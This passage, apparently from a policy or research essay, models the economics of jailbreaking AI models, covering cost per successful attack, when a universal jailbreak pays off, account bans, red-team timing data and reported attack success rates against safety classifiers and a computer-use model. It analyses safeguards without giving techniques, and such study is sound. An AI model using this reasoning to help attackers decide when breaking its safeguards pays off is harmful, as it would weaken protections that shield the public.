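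*N* = 1 + (1 − *p*)*N*, so *N* = 1/*p*

The attacker may also have spent an amount *D* on developing the method. If the method produces *U* successful uses, the average cost of each is:

cost per success = *c*/*p* + *D*/*U*

Attackers pay to replace banned accounts as well as for each request. Suppose a request costs $0.10 and has a 2% chance of getting the account banned, and a new account costs $20. Each attempt then costs an average of $0.10 + 0.02 × $20, or $0.50. In this example, monitoring makes attempts five times as expensive without blocking any more of them.

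Suppose each attempt costs $0.50. An attacker who searches separately for each harmful answer, with a 0.1% chance of success per attempt, spends an average of $500 per answer. If the attacker instead spends $50,000 developing a universal jailbreak that works on half of all attempts, each answer costs an average of $1 plus a share of the $50,000.

| Successful uses | Cost per answer with separate searches | Cost per answer with a universal jailbreak |
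|---|---|---|
| 1 | $500 | $50,001 |
| 10 | $500 | $5,001 |
| 100 | $500 | $501 |
| 1,000 | $500 | $51 |
| 10,000 | $500 | $6 |

For a single answer, searching directly is cheaper, but the universal jailbreak becomes cheaper after just over 100 uses. Those uses can be spread across many people, so a jailbreak that is too expensive for any individual could still be worthwhile for a group that shares or sells it. Someone who gets it free pays only $1 per answer.

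Quick repairs matter because they limit *U*. If the provider blocks the jailbreak after 50 uses, each answer costs $1,001, twice as much as with separate searches. But if running the same search method on the repaired system costs another $5,000 and gives 50 more uses, each of those costs only $101. UK AISI's automated attack from February 2026 had a similar cost structure. It took months to develop, but a run against Anthropic's classifiers cost only about $330.

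The model can also be applied to UK AISI's time measurements. If an expert's time costs $200 an hour, the rise from 10 minutes to seven hours increases the development cost from about $33 to $1,400. Spread over 1,000 uses, that is an increase from about 3 cents to $1.40 per use. The increase would hardly deter a criminal group that already employs such an expert, but it could still stop someone who lacks the skill and can't safely hire someone who has it. The weapons classifiers are mainly designed to stop this kind of person.

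An average success rate can also give a misleading estimate of how many attempts a particular target takes. In July, Anthropic reported that Shade succeeded in 0.54% of 2,800 attempts against Opus 5 when the model controlled a computer through its graphical interface. The formula gives about 185 attempts per success. But all of the roughly 15 successes came from one of the 14 scenarios, where a success took about 13 attempts on average. All 200 attempts failed in each of the other 13 scenarios.

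### When the attacker will pay

An attack makes economic sense only if the attacker expects to gain more than it costs. At $51 per answer, it's worth paying for an exploit that could bring in $100,000 in ransom, but not for a scam message that earns $5. The same guardrail could therefore stop most everyday misuse but do little against the most profitable kinds. Politically motivated attackers may accept costs that no commercial criminal would.

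How much capability an attacker gains from a jailbreak also matters. If an open model gives the same help for $20, raising the cost of jailbreaking a closed model from $51 to $5,000 prevents no harm.

A closed model's lead over open ones may not last long. UK AISI reported in mid-2026 that two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap was six to ten months. If this pattern continues, even perfect safeguards on closed models would keep a new cyber ability from attackers for only a matter of months.

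A delay can still be useful. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* calls the period before an ability becomes cheap and widely available an "adaptation buffer". During that time, software companies could, for example, use a strong model to find and fix vulnerabilities in their own programs. The safeguards would have succeeded if they kept attackers from gaining the ability until the most important fixes were in place.

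### The missing costs

None of these measurements covers what real attackers spend. The tests record how long skilled people take when they have permission to attack. These testers don't need to hide their identity and usually earn a salary whether or not they succeed. Real attackers have to obtain accounts and risk prosecution, and some may give up long before they find a jailbreak. But they may save money by using stolen accounts or published techniques.

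Providers have some of the missing information. For accounts they have banned, they could report how many requests were blocked before the first harmful answer, how long the account stayed open, and how many linked accounts the attacker used. These figures would exclude attackers the providers never caught. Investigators and researchers could add the prices that criminals charge each other for accounts and working jailbreaks. A rising price for jailbreaks of one system could mean that they had become harder to find or that more people wanted them.

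Better tests would also help. UK AISI could have teams of similar skill attack successive models with the same access, target behaviours and standard for success, and record failed searches as well as successful ones. Repeating older attacks on each new model would show which still worked. Giving a new team only the published methods would show how much of the original effort is still needed once those methods have been developed.
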